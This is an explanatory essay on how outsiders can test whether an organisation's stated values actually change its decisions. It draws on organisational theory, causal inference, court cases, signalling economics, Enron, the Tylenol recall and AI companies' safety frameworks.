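# Testing whether an organisation's stated values change its decisions

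## Stated values, enacted values and the gap between them

Companies, charities and public bodies publish statements of what they care about. A statement may be a few words on a website, a code of ethics that staff must sign or, at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, a long policy on safety testing. A *stated value* is any value, principle or priority that an organisation publicly declares as its own. Researchers in organisational studies and business ethics have long asked whether such declarations change what an organisation decides, and people who oversee AI companies have lately had to ask this too.

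The American energy company Enron is the standard example of a gap between stated and enacted values. Its annual report for 2000 listed four values near the back: communication, respect, integrity and excellence. Enron's *Code of Ethics* (2000), a 64-page booklet that the chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent to all employees that July, lists the same four and adds that "Ruthlessness, callousness and arrogance don't belong here." Enron, then the seventh largest publicly traded corporation in the United States, declared bankruptcy in December 2001. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that the directors had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting and billions of dollars of off-the-books activity that made the company look healthier than it was. A reader in 2000 could not have told from the list of values whether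 Enron acted on them.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

The standard account of this gap comes from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who argued in 1974 that people carry two theories of action. A person's *espoused theory* is how they say they would behave in a given situation, and their *theory-in-use* is the set of rules that best fits what they do, which may differ. The reference article *Chris Argyris* quotes their comparison with grammar, in which managers follow assumptions about themselves and other people much as speakers follow grammatical rules that many of them could not write down.

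In the article's example, someone rushes out of the office and tells colleagues that a client has a crisis, when the real reason is boredom with the paperwork. They may believe their own explanation. If few people know their own theory-in-use, a sincere "yes, we act on our values" is weak evidence, and anyone testing an organisation has to look at what its people do.

Argyris and Schön also described the *governing variables* to look for in a theory-in-use, which are the things a person tries to keep within acceptable limits. For a manager these might be profit, reputation and the safety of a product. Usually all of them can stay within limits at once. When they can't, whichever one the manager lets slip mattered less than the others, whatever the manager says. EBSCO's encyclopaedia entry *Espoused Values* applies the idea to whole organisations: when two stated values clash, managers rank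 them by how they settle the clash.

The research supporting these ideas is limited, given how well known they are. Argyris reported that nearly everyone studied acted on a defensive theory-in-use, aimed at winning and avoiding embarrassment, while most people espoused something far more open. But Argyris and his close associates did most of those studies. The basic distinction between espoused theory and theory-in-use still holds, because it depends only on the fact that people often misdescribe their own behaviour.

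Applied to organisations, the distinction is between stated values and *enacted values*, the priorities an observer can infer from what an organisation regularly does, whether or not it has declared them. Stated and enacted values can coincide. In the same annual report that listed the four values, Enron's leaders told shareholders that the company was "laser-focused on earnings per share". This was also a publicly stated priority, and it fits what the Senate investigators found much better than "integrity" does.

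Researchers also speak of *aspirational values*, which leaders want their organisation to have and know it lacks, and *attributed values*, which other people ascribe to it. Staff are a useful source on attributed values because they see decisions that outsiders never hear about, but their reports are still opinions and are only weakly related to the published list of values. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether a sentence such as "we act with integrity" expresses a belief about the company, a hope for it or a sales pitch.

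An organisation also has no single mind. Argyris and Schön thought that each member builds a partial picture of how the whole works and keeps revising it. So a company's sales and safety teams could honestly give incompatible accounts of what the company puts first, and both could be right about their own part of it.

### Decoupling

An organisation's words and conduct can differ for decades without anyone intending to deceive. Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained how in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They observed that organisations adopt many policies, departments and programmes because society expects them to. A university, for example, keeps the departments that a university is supposed to have, whatever the enrolment. Meeting such expectations brings legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival, even where the policy does nothing for the work itself or, as often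 happens, hinders it. An organisation would lose efficiency if it enforced every such policy to the letter, but it would lose its standing if it dropped them. The stable solution is to keep the policies while letting daily work proceed independently of them, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) described how organisations maintain a gap between what they say and what they do. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work closely. They keep goals vague or measure activity instead of results. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and pays less attention to how many it cures. Managers also avoid collecting figures that would show performance. People inside the organisation assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also tend to accept credentials at face value.

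Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who maintain appearances often work hard to make things turn out well. They predicted that decoupled organisations would minimise inspection, because an inspection makes the gap between stated values and practice public. If they were right, an auditor should expect the least access at organisations where stated values have the least effect on decisions. Restricted access is only weak evidence of such a gap, though, because companies have many ordinary reasons for secrecy.

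That paper was a theoretical argument with illustrations. *Explaining institutional decoupling: the case of stock repurchase programs*, by Westphal and Zajac, provides a measured case. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations faced pressure to show that they had their managers under control. One accepted way was to adopt a share buyback programme, in which a company spends spare cash on its own shares, keeping that cash out of managers' hands. Westphal and Zajac followed these programmes over six years. Some companies bought shares, while others formally adopted a programme but carried on investing as if it did not exist. Buybacks are easier to check than a value such as "respect" because share purchases are recorded in the accounts.

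Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that researchers' focus on this gap had led them to miss another. In *policy-practice decoupling*, an organisation has a policy but does not follow it, as with the symbolic buybacks. In *means-ends decoupling*, it follows the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell thought that means-ends decoupling had become the more common and consequential kind as organisations came under growing pressure to account for themselves and follow their own policies. They also expected organisations that monitor activities with unclear effects to develop more complicated structures, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their core goals.

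A producer certified under a sustainability standard, such as a label for responsibly caught fish, can meet every rule while the fishery fails to recover. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) noted that some studies of such standards found better social and environmental results, while others found a modest effect, none at all or a negative one. Wijen attributed much of the problem to opacity. Outsiders can barely see what producers do, causes and effects are hard to trace, and results are hard to measure. To prevent cheating, the people who write a standard therefore make its rules concrete and uniform and attach strong incentives to them. But rigid rules suit local conditions badly and discourage producers from thinking about the goal for themselves, so closer compliance can take practice further from the standard's purpose.

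An organisation can do what it promised without achieving the promise's purpose, and an audit may miss this. For example, an AI developer might promise to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and do so each time. If the tests cannot detect a particular dangerous ability, an auditor who checks only that the tests took place will still report that the developer kept its promise.

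### Ethics washing and its neighbours

Critics often accuse AI companies of *ethics washing*. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) applies the term to cases in which a company uses ethics to help its reputation without being bound by it. Such a company publishes a values page and a principles document, but product plans, release dates and partnerships determine its decisions.

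Wilfley and colleagues examined 424 web articles that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a related word. The article that used these words most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title included one of them. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The counts show a real pattern in how OpenAI talks, but they are poor evidence for or against ethics washing, which is defined by whether anything constrains decisions. A company could accept strict limits in the name of "safety" without ever mentioning ethics, or write about ethics every week and ignore it when making decisions.

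In a *plain failure*, by contrast, an organisation falls short of something it was trying to do, as when a company pays for a safety programme, staffs it properly and still ships a defective product. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses developed locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional or could emerge without anyone intending it. Motive is therefore hard to infer from the gap alone and easier to infer from what managers knew about it and what they did once they knew, which is one reason to want the internal documents.

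*Hypocrisy* means professing a value while knowingly acting against it. Ethics washing doesn't require such a contradiction. A company could set up an ethics board for show, describe its powers accurately, and never bring it a decision that mattered. Hypocrisy can also occur without ethics washing, as when a manager pads expenses while preaching thrift to the staff, with no public audience to impress.

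Another case is *honest aspiration*, where the people making the statement admit the gap. "We want to halve injuries by 2030, and last year we missed our target" describes a value that the company does not yet live up to, without deceiving anyone. The article on Argyris treats a moderate gap as useful because it gives people something to reflect on, so long as the words and the practice stay connected. Meyer and Rowan explained why organisations might avoid this candour, since promising reform means conceding that the present arrangement is not good enough. Willingness to concede this is some reason to believe the promise, but not a strong one, because an organisation can go on promising reform indefinitely. In any single year, the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell describe would look much like sincere effort. A deadline makes the two easier to tell apart if someone later checks whether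 it was met.

### How testable a statement is

These distinctions are much easier to apply to some statements than to others. Enron's documents happen to contain the whole range.

A stated value is hardest to test when it is a single word. "Integrity" rules out almost no decisions, because people can describe nearly any decision as showing integrity.

A principle is easier to test than a single word like "integrity". Enron spelled out integrity partly as "When we say we will do something, we will do it", and a researcher can check whether the company kept a particular promise. But the principle leaves open which promises count, how long the company has to keep them, and what should happen when keeping one would be ruinous, so both sides of an argument about a real decision could appeal to it.

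The most testable statement is a *commitment*, a stated value specific enough to check whether the organisation kept it. The best commitments name a trigger and a required action. Enron's code, for example, barred full-time officers and employees from sharing in the profits of an entity that did business with Enron unless they first disclosed the interest in writing to the chairman and chief executive, who then had to determine that it did not harm the company. The outside interest is the trigger, and the disclosure and the determination are the required actions.

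Because the rule was specific, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could establish exactly what happened to it. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, wanted to run private investment partnerships that would do business mainly with Enron. Lay agreed to waive the rule and asked the board to ratify his decision. The board approved waivers in June 1999, October 1999 and October 2000. It approved the first in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and an investment in a power plant. The partnerships made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense. Two directors later maintained that the board had "applied" the code rather than waived it, but the presentations for all three partnerships had included explicit requests for a waiver. The marketing document for the second partnership named two more Enron finance officers as principals,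 and neither had a waiver.

The rule was testable, but it did not stop the deal in Fastow's case, and Enron could even claim to have followed it because the code allowed for exceptions. A precise commitment is valuable because outsiders can check whether an organisation kept it, but precision does not make the organisation keep it. The exceptions usually deserve the closest reading, because they tend to restore discretion that the drafters took out of the rule. As Wijen warns, a rule precise enough to check may also be precise about the wrong thing.

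The *frontier safety frameworks* published by AI companies are unusually testable statements. Each sets out how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons or mounting large cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The frameworks usually set a capability threshold, describe tests for whether a model has reached it, and list safeguards that the company must have in place before it releases the model or, in some versions, continues to develop it. Few corporate value statements specify a trigger and a required action, especially in an industry where delays can be so expensive. An outsider can ask whether the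 tests came before the release, what they found, and whether the safeguards were ready. The answers still depend heavily on the developer, which generally chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how much to publish. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, and have done so, in some cases loosening their commitments.

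## What it means for a value to change a decision

A value changes a decision only if the organisation would have decided differently without it. An outsider can't establish this just by checking that a company kept a commitment, because a company that never wanted to sell weapons can promise not to sell them and keep the promise for decades. Philosophers call this relation *counterfactual dependence*, and David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation on it in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis's definition is that one actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

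Statisticians write the same idea as a pair of *potential outcomes*. Let V be 1 if the organisation holds the value and 0 if it does not, and let D(V=1) and D(V=0) be the decisions it would make in each case. The value changed the decision if

D(V=1) ≠ D(V=0)

Suppose a company with a safety policy postpones a product. The observed decision, D(V=1), is "postpone". Nobody can observe D(V=0), the decision the same company would have made that week without the policy, because the company did have the policy. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Full access to the company's files would not solve this problem, since the files record only what happened.

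Holland described two ways round the problem. One is to assume that the thing being studied behaves as it did before. A scientist may assume this of laboratory equipment, and an auditor may assume it of a company when comparing a decision with one the company made before it had the policy. The other is to estimate the average effect across many organisations instead of the effect on one, as comparisons between firms and experiments on ethics codes do. Both methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

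### Specifying the missing case

Anyone using this notation has to decide what V=0 stands for. Holland argued that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Coaching can be a cause of a student's good exam result, because the teacher could have withheld it. "She did well because she is a woman" does not meet this condition, because nobody could change that attribute and still be dealing with the same person. "The company delayed the launch because it is a responsible company" has the same problem. "The company delayed because its policy required a test result that it did not have" is much better, since the board could have adopted a policy without that requirement.

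Holland was unsure whether a student's choice to study could count as a cause of her doing well. Many corporate values raise the same doubt, because managers follow them voluntarily and no experimenter could cleanly remove them. An auditor can at least specify which change they mean. Deleting a value from a company's website would probably not change its decisions, but the company might decide differently if its board had never adopted the value, trained staff in it or given anyone the power to enforce it.

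The imagined change should also be small. Lewis held the past fixed until just before the supposed change, which excludes *backtracking*, or reasoning from the change to a different past. If an AI company's founders started it out of concern about safety, someone backtracking would reason that without that value today, the founders must never have cared, so there would be no company and no decision to discuss. American judges follow a similar rule in discrimination cases. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020) describes the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". For a launch decision, that means removing only the value and keeping the same staff, product, rivals and laws.

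Some decisions are so close that even the people making them could not have predicted the result. Lewis later extended the definition to cover chance, so that a decision depends on a value if the decision would have been much less likely without that value.

### Conformity, rationalisation and correlation

When companies offer proof that their values matter, they often show only *conformity*, meaning that a decision matches a value. This is weaker than counterfactual dependence. A carmaker that lists safety among its values and recalls a faulty model has conformed to that value, but if a regulator ordered the recall, the carmaker would have recalled the model even without holding that value.

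*Rationalisation* is citing a value or principle to justify a decision reached on other grounds. When the US Commerce Department decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, Secretary Wilbur Ross explained that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court compared this explanation with the department's internal record. It found that Commerce had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to request the question (passage reprinted in LexisNexis, *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). The Court concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived", which nobody could have learned from the public explanation alone.

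An organisation may also find a good reason for a decision only after making it. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), Ann Hopkins sued an accounting firm that had put her candidacy for partnership on hold. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, held that an employer could not defend itself with a legitimate reason that had not motivated it at the time. Showing that a decision would have been justified is different from showing that the employer would have made it. A company that searches its list of principles after a decision and finds one that fits has shown only that the decision would have been justified.

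A correlation between organisations' stated values and their decisions can be evidence that the values changed some of those decisions. Imagine 100 AI developers with a written commitment to delay unsafe launches and 100 without one. Tests find a serious problem at every company, and 60 of the committed companies delay, compared with 20 of the others. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows what such figures can establish about a single case. It defines the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. If the commitments were as good as randomly assigned, about 20 of the 100 committed companies would have delayed anyway. At least 40 of the 60 delays therefore depended on the commitment, so the probability of necessity is at least two thirds.

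The probability could be as high as 1 if the 20 companies that would have delayed without a commitment were all among the 40 that launched with one. A nervous company that would otherwise have delayed might launch because it had a checklist and passed it. If no company reacts this way, an assumption called *monotonicity*, the probability is exactly two thirds. Even an ideal experiment would therefore give only a probability that the commitment mattered to one particular company's delay. These bounds are still the usual starting point, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them by adding partial knowledge of what causes what.

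### Selection

Companies choose their commitments, and many promise what they already do. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument about treaties. Other scholars had found that states generally comply with their agreements without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. They gave the analogy of a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

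Selection can make the invented figures misleading. Suppose the committed companies were more cautious to begin with, and the number that delayed would have been 60 with or without a written promise. An outsider would still see 60 delays against 20, but the commitment would have had no effect on average. Tian and Pearl's more general formula would then put the probability of necessity between 0 and two thirds, or at 0 under monotonicity.

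Downs and colleagues wanted to know a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states change their behaviour compared with having no treaty. They suggested estimating this from states' behaviour at the time of signing or from the earlier trend, and admitted that both estimates are crude. An auditor can do the same with a company by looking at its conduct in the year before it published a commitment. A commitment that only describes that year's practice has no depth on the day of publication, but it may gain some later if competition would otherwise have weakened the practice.

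### When several reasons point the same way

An *overdetermined decision* is one that law, profit or reputation would have produced even without the stated value. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election won by eleven votes to none. No single vote made a difference, since the candidate would still have won without it, but it would be odd to conclude that the votes had nothing to do with the result.

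An invented company plans to launch an AI assistant in June. Testers find that the assistant sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The company has promised not to launch products with such known dangers, its lawyers expect lawsuits, and a newspaper is preparing a hostile story. The company delays the launch. An outsider does not know which of three rules its managers follow: delay for any one of these reasons, delay only if at least two apply, or ignore the safety promise and delay for legal risk or bad publicity.

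| Safety value held | Legal risk | Bad publicity | Any one reason is enough | Two reasons are needed | Safety value is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Yes | Yes | No | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| No | Yes | No | Delay | Launch | Delay |
| Yes | No | No | Delay | Launch | Launch |
| No | No | No | Launch | Launch | Launch |

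The top row shows what happened, and the company delays under every rule. The next row removes only the value, and the decision stays the same. So by the plain definition, the value did not change this decision, even if the managers would have delayed for safety alone.

To isolate the effect of a safety value on launch decisions, an observer needs two cases that differ only in whether safety is a reason to delay, and in which the other reasons don't already settle the decision. When there is neither legal risk nor bad publicity, a safety concern changes the decision of managers who need one reason to delay. When there is legal risk alone, it changes the decision of managers who need two. It never changes the decision of managers who ignore safety. A company that launches when safety is the only reason to delay can therefore still have a value that matters, because safety may change its decision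 when there is another reason to delay.

Dates can sometimes show how managers decided when only one reason had been raised. If managers stopped the launch on 3 March, the lawyers first mentioned lawsuits on 10 March and the newspaper called on 12 March, then safety was the only one of the three reasons anyone had raised when the launch was stopped. Without the safety value, the lawyers might still have stopped the launch later. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The one who shot killed the victim, who would have died anyway. Similarly, a safety value can have stopped a launch even if other reasons would have kept the product from coming out in June.

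For such cases, Chockler and Halpern define a factor's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. In the top row of the table, the value's degree of responsibility is 1/3 if any one reason is enough, 1/2 if two are needed and 0 if managers ignore the value. The measure seems to fit how people think about responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes an experiment in which it predicted participants' ratings of each player's responsibility for a team's result better than a simple counterfactual test did. But an auditor would need to know which rule the managers followed before calculating it.

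Judges face overdetermination in practice because employers often have both lawful and unlawful reasons for the same decision. Justice Brennan asked whether the unlawful reason was among those the employer would have given, if truthful, at the moment of the decision. If it was, the employer could still escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without it. In *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a teacher's protected speech might have played a "substantial part" in a school board's refusal to rehire him without changing the outcome. An auditor should likewise check separately whether a value was among the managers' real reasons and whether the decision depended on it, since the first can be true without the second.

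### Values that are hard to trace

In *Mt. Healthy*, the superintendent's letter explaining the refusal to rehire a teacher cited "a notable lack of tact", and gave as examples a telephone call to a radio station about a dress code and obscene gestures at pupils. Almost any complaint about a colleague could be described as a lack of tact, so tact is as hard to test as "integrity". A vague value may still affect how people feel about their work, but if every option satisfies it, nobody can say what the organisation would have done differently without it.

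When staff have thoroughly absorbed a value, its effect is hard to detect because they rule out options before the decision meeting. An engineer who knows that the company will not sell face recognition to the police never drafts the proposal. By the launch meeting, every remaining option complies, and the minutes show no disagreement. An auditor who asks only what the meeting would have decided without the value will find that it made no difference. The auditor needs to ask what options staff would have drawn up without it. Abandoned drafts can help, as can a list of products that similar companies proposed and this one did not. But a missing product is weak evidence, since the company may have lacked the skill or the customers.

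Many decisions also involve too many people for anyone to identify the deciding influence. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, 32 partners at Price Waterhouse submitted comments on Hopkins. Thirteen supported her, three wanted to put her on hold, eight opposed her and eight said they did not know enough. Nobody could rerun the process without the remarks based on sex stereotypes. Brennan instead traced how the remarks had contributed to the result. The firm had invited the comments, some of them rested on stereotypes, its Policy Board had relied on them for an important part of its decision, and the firm had never disclaimed them. An auditor can trace a safety concern in the same way, from the person who raised it to the document that conveyed it and the people who acted on it. This establishes that the concern was among the reasons for the decision, but not that the decision depended on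 it. The justices sent Hopkins's case back to the lower courts to resolve that second question.

### Criteria for an outsider

Since nobody can observe D(V=0), an outsider has to rely on signs that the decision would have been different. The obstacles above suggest four criteria:

- The organisation declared the value before it faced the decision.
- The value ruled out at least one option that was otherwise available.
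- The decision was a *conflict case*, in which the value and the organisation's commercial interest pointed to different options.
- Evidence from the time links the value to the choice.

Requiring an organisation to declare a value before it makes a decision makes it harder to invent one afterwards. A family newspaper that has refused tobacco advertising for forty years, but writes the rule down only when a journalist asks, would fail this criterion because it had no stated value, only an enacted one that plainly governed what it did. An early declaration can also mislead, because a company that has already decided to cancel a product can publish a principle on Monday and cancel on Friday. The declaration therefore has to come before the company knows which option the value would favour.

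A value may change how a company does something without changing the main choice. Suppose the company launches in June as planned but spends an extra two million dollars on filters because of the value. The value excluded the option of launching in June without the filters, but auditors will miss this if they treat "launch in June" as a single option. They have to describe the options in enough detail to catch such changes, but not so much that a reworded press release counts as a changed decision.

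The invented launch fails the third criterion because lawsuits and a hostile story gave the company commercial reasons to delay. Cases where a value conflicts with the company's interests remove much of this problem, and the more the company gives up, the stronger the evidence can be that the value changed the decision. But a shopkeeper whose honesty attracts customers may never face such a conflict, and might still stay honest at a loss. Some conflicts are also only apparent. A delay may look like a sacrifice of revenue when the engineers could not have finished by June anyway, so an auditor needs to know what managers believed about the company's interests when they decided.

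Evidence from the time of the decision is the hardest to do without, but it is also the easiest to stage. The Justice Department's request for census data was a real document but misleading, because Commerce had solicited it. Messages between colleagues who disagreed are better evidence than minutes written with an auditor in mind. An organisation whose staff all share a value may have no such messages, since nobody needed to argue. An auditor who insists on all four criteria will therefore miss some values that do change decisions, but companies will find it much harder to pass off an easy decision as a principled one.

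### Whether an organisation can hold a value

One might object that only people hold values. A company's directors, engineers and salespeople want different things, so "the company's value" may not refer to anything that could be present or absent.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a puzzle called the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose a company's policy is to delay a launch whenever the danger is serious and the safeguards are not ready. Three executives have to apply it. Ana thinks both conditions hold, so she wants to delay. Ben thinks the danger is serious but the safeguards are ready, and Carla thinks the safeguards are not ready but the danger is minor, so both want to launch. A majority therefore thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the safeguards are not ready, and a majority wants to launch. If they vote on the launch, the company goes ahead and contradicts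 its own policy. If they vote on each condition and then apply the policy, the company delays, although two of them wanted to launch.

Pettit argues that any group that declares purposes will face such dilemmas and must resolve them by being consistent as a group, even if that means overriding its members' individual views. He concludes that such groups are subjects with minds of their own. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the example still shows that when the executives vote on the conditions, the delay depends on the policy, and that nobody could discover this by asking each executive what they wanted.

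The definition of counterfactual dependence does not require a collective mind either. In Pauer-Studer's (2014) summary, Christian List and Pettit later defined an agent by a method of turning beliefs and motives into actions. For a company, V=1 can mean that its method of deciding includes the rule and that someone has the power to apply it. The sceptic still has a point about sincerity, since there may be no fact about whether a company as a whole believes in what it published. A test could also credit the organisation with what one person did. If a launch stopped only because a particular executive objected, and any likely successor would have let it through, the decision depended on that executive's values rather than on the company's published ones.

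## Why costly decisions are stronger evidence

A company can publish "safety comes first" even if its managers would not give up a single sale for safety. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it does not directly change the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that when the two sides' interests coincide, the sender can reveal everything and the audience can believe it, but when their interests are directly opposed, neither side does better than if the messages were meaningless.

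The interests of companies and the public usually align only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a company's carefulness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. Customers want to trust the company exactly as much as it deserves, and the company wants 0.1 more trust than that. It cannot credibly announce its exact number, because a company at 0.5 would announce 0.6 and customers would learn to discount the claim. Under the simplest assumptions, the company can do no better than choose between two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Customers respond with trust of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range.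 A company at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. Companies below 0.3 prefer the lower message and companies above it prefer the higher one, so both messages are honest. If the company wants at least 0.25 more trust than it deserves, customers can learn nothing from any message it sends.

Many companies want as much trust as they can get. The MIT notes show that a sender whose wishes don't depend on the truth must be indifferent between all the messages it ever sends. A company that always wants more trust can be indifferent only if every message earns the same amount, so customers learn nothing from the messages. Customers learn almost nothing from a one-word value such as "integrity", because careful and careless companies both publish it.

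*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end are claims that people can verify, so a sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. A commitment that specifies a trigger and a required action is closer to the verifiable end, because someone may catch the company breaking it.

### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an action can convey information that words cannot. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* uses warranties to explain when this works. A warranty costs the maker of a reliable product little, because few buyers will claim on it, but it costs the maker of a shoddy product a lot. Offering a warranty therefore gives buyers some evidence that the product is reliable.

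Spence's own example was schooling, which he revisited in his Nobel lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (Spence, 2002). In a simple version, some workers produce 2 units and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but a course costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, only the more productive workers gain by graduating, so employers can tell the two groups apart.

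An expensive act is evidence of a company's values only if companies that hold those values are more likely to do it. A $5 million advertising campaign about ethics costs the same whether or not the company means it, and may bring in the same business. Suppose instead that two software companies each turn down a $5 million contract for a surveillance tool, and only one has managers who object to surveillance. Both companies lose the same money, but the managers who object also avoid work they would have hated. They give up less overall, so they are more likely to refuse.

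### How far one act should move an outsider

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can quantify this. A company is "sincere" here if it gives the value real weight when making decisions. An outsider initially thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not, then learns whether it did something cheap, such as publishing a code, or something costly, such as withdrawing a profitable product. The rates below are invented.

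| Act | Sincere companies that do it | Insincere companies that do it | Probability of sincerity if the company does it | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The figures come from a hypothetical group of 100 sincere and 100 insincere companies. In this group, 90 sincere and 80 insincere companies do the cheap act, so 53% of the companies that do it (90 of 170) are sincere. Only 60 sincere and 10 insincere companies do the costly act, so 86% of the companies that do it (60 of 70) are sincere. Of the 130 companies that don't do the costly act, 40 are sincere, or 31%. The fall from 50% to 31% is smaller than the rise from 50% to 86% because many sincere companies also fail the test. They may be short of cash, or may honestly think the value did not apply.

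Refusing to make even a small sacrifice for a stated value counts against an organisation's sincerity nearly as much as refusing to make a large one. Publishing a code is weak evidence that an organisation is sincere, but not having one is fairly strong evidence that it isn't if almost every other organisation in its industry does.

About fifteen cheap acts would match the costly decision as evidence, but only if each were independent of the others. They rarely are, because a company that publishes a code of conduct for show will probably put up posters too.

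Nobody has measured these rates for real companies, so the method can't give a precise answer in a real case. But it does show that an auditor most needs to estimate how many companies without the value would have made the same decision. A higher cost matters only because it usually lowers that number.

### Estimating the cost

The cost of a decision is the difference between the profit managers expected from the option they chose and the profit they expected from the most profitable option they gave up. Estimates usually start with forgone revenue, but profit is a better measure because a company that turns down a contract also saves the expense of carrying it out.

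Delays are harder to price. Suppose a product should earn $10 million a month in profit for three years, and the company postpones it by three months:

- If customers wait and the three years simply start later, the company loses only the interest, about $7 million at 10% a year.
- If the product will become obsolete on the same date regardless, the company loses three months of profit, or $30 million.
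- If a rival also takes a tenth of the customers for good, that costs another $33 million over the remaining 33 months, for a total of $63 million.

An auditor should then compare the loss with the company's size. A loss of $63 million could bankrupt a start-up, but it is less than 1% of yearly profits for a company that makes $10 billion a year. The same comparison applies when an AI company refuses a contract or cancels a release.

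Only costs that managers could foresee count as a sacrifice. If a toy company expects a recall to cost $1 million and it ends up costing $50 million, the company has shown it was willing to lose $1 million. If managers expected to lose $50 million but sales recovered, they still accepted that loss when they decided.

With several such estimates, an outsider can put bounds on the *price at which a value gives way*, the smallest loss that would make the company abandon it. If a company keeps to a value when doing so costs $2 million or $10 million, but drops it at $50 million, the price is somewhere between $10 million and $50 million. A company that abandons a value to avoid an enormous loss may still keep to it when the loss is smaller. The price should also rise with the harm at stake, since we expect a company to spend more to prevent a death than to prevent a rash. If a company gives up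 $100 million in one case but won't give up $5 million in another where the harm is similar, something other than the value probably explains the difference.

### Johnson & Johnson and the Tylenol recall

The American health care company Johnson & Johnson provides the textbook example of a costly decision that honoured a stated value. Its statement of values, *Our Credo*, dates from 1943. The current version begins, "We believe our first responsibility is to the patients, doctors and nurses", and puts stockholders last.

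In the autumn of 1982, seven people died after taking capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. That November, Moore (1982) reconstructed the company's response in *The fight to save Tylenol*. The news reached headquarters on Thursday, 30 September. By early Friday, managers knew that the poisoned capsules came from two plants, and concluded that the tampering had happened in Chicago. On Monday the chairman, James Burke, went to Washington, where the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against the broad recall he had begun to favour. The FBI did not want the poisoner to feel powerful, and the FDA thought a recall might cause more anxiety than it relieved. On Tuesday, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA agreed that Burke had to recall all Tylenol capsules, some 31 million bottles.

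The company put the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax. That was just under 2% of its annual sales of $5.4 billion, but it cut third-quarter earnings to 51 cents a share, from 78 cents a year earlier. The burden would have been far heavier for the subsidiary that made Tylenol if the subsidiary had been a separate company. Burke told Moore that the company's size had made the decision easier, and that it had been hard to convince the subsidiary's managers "that we didn't care what it cost".

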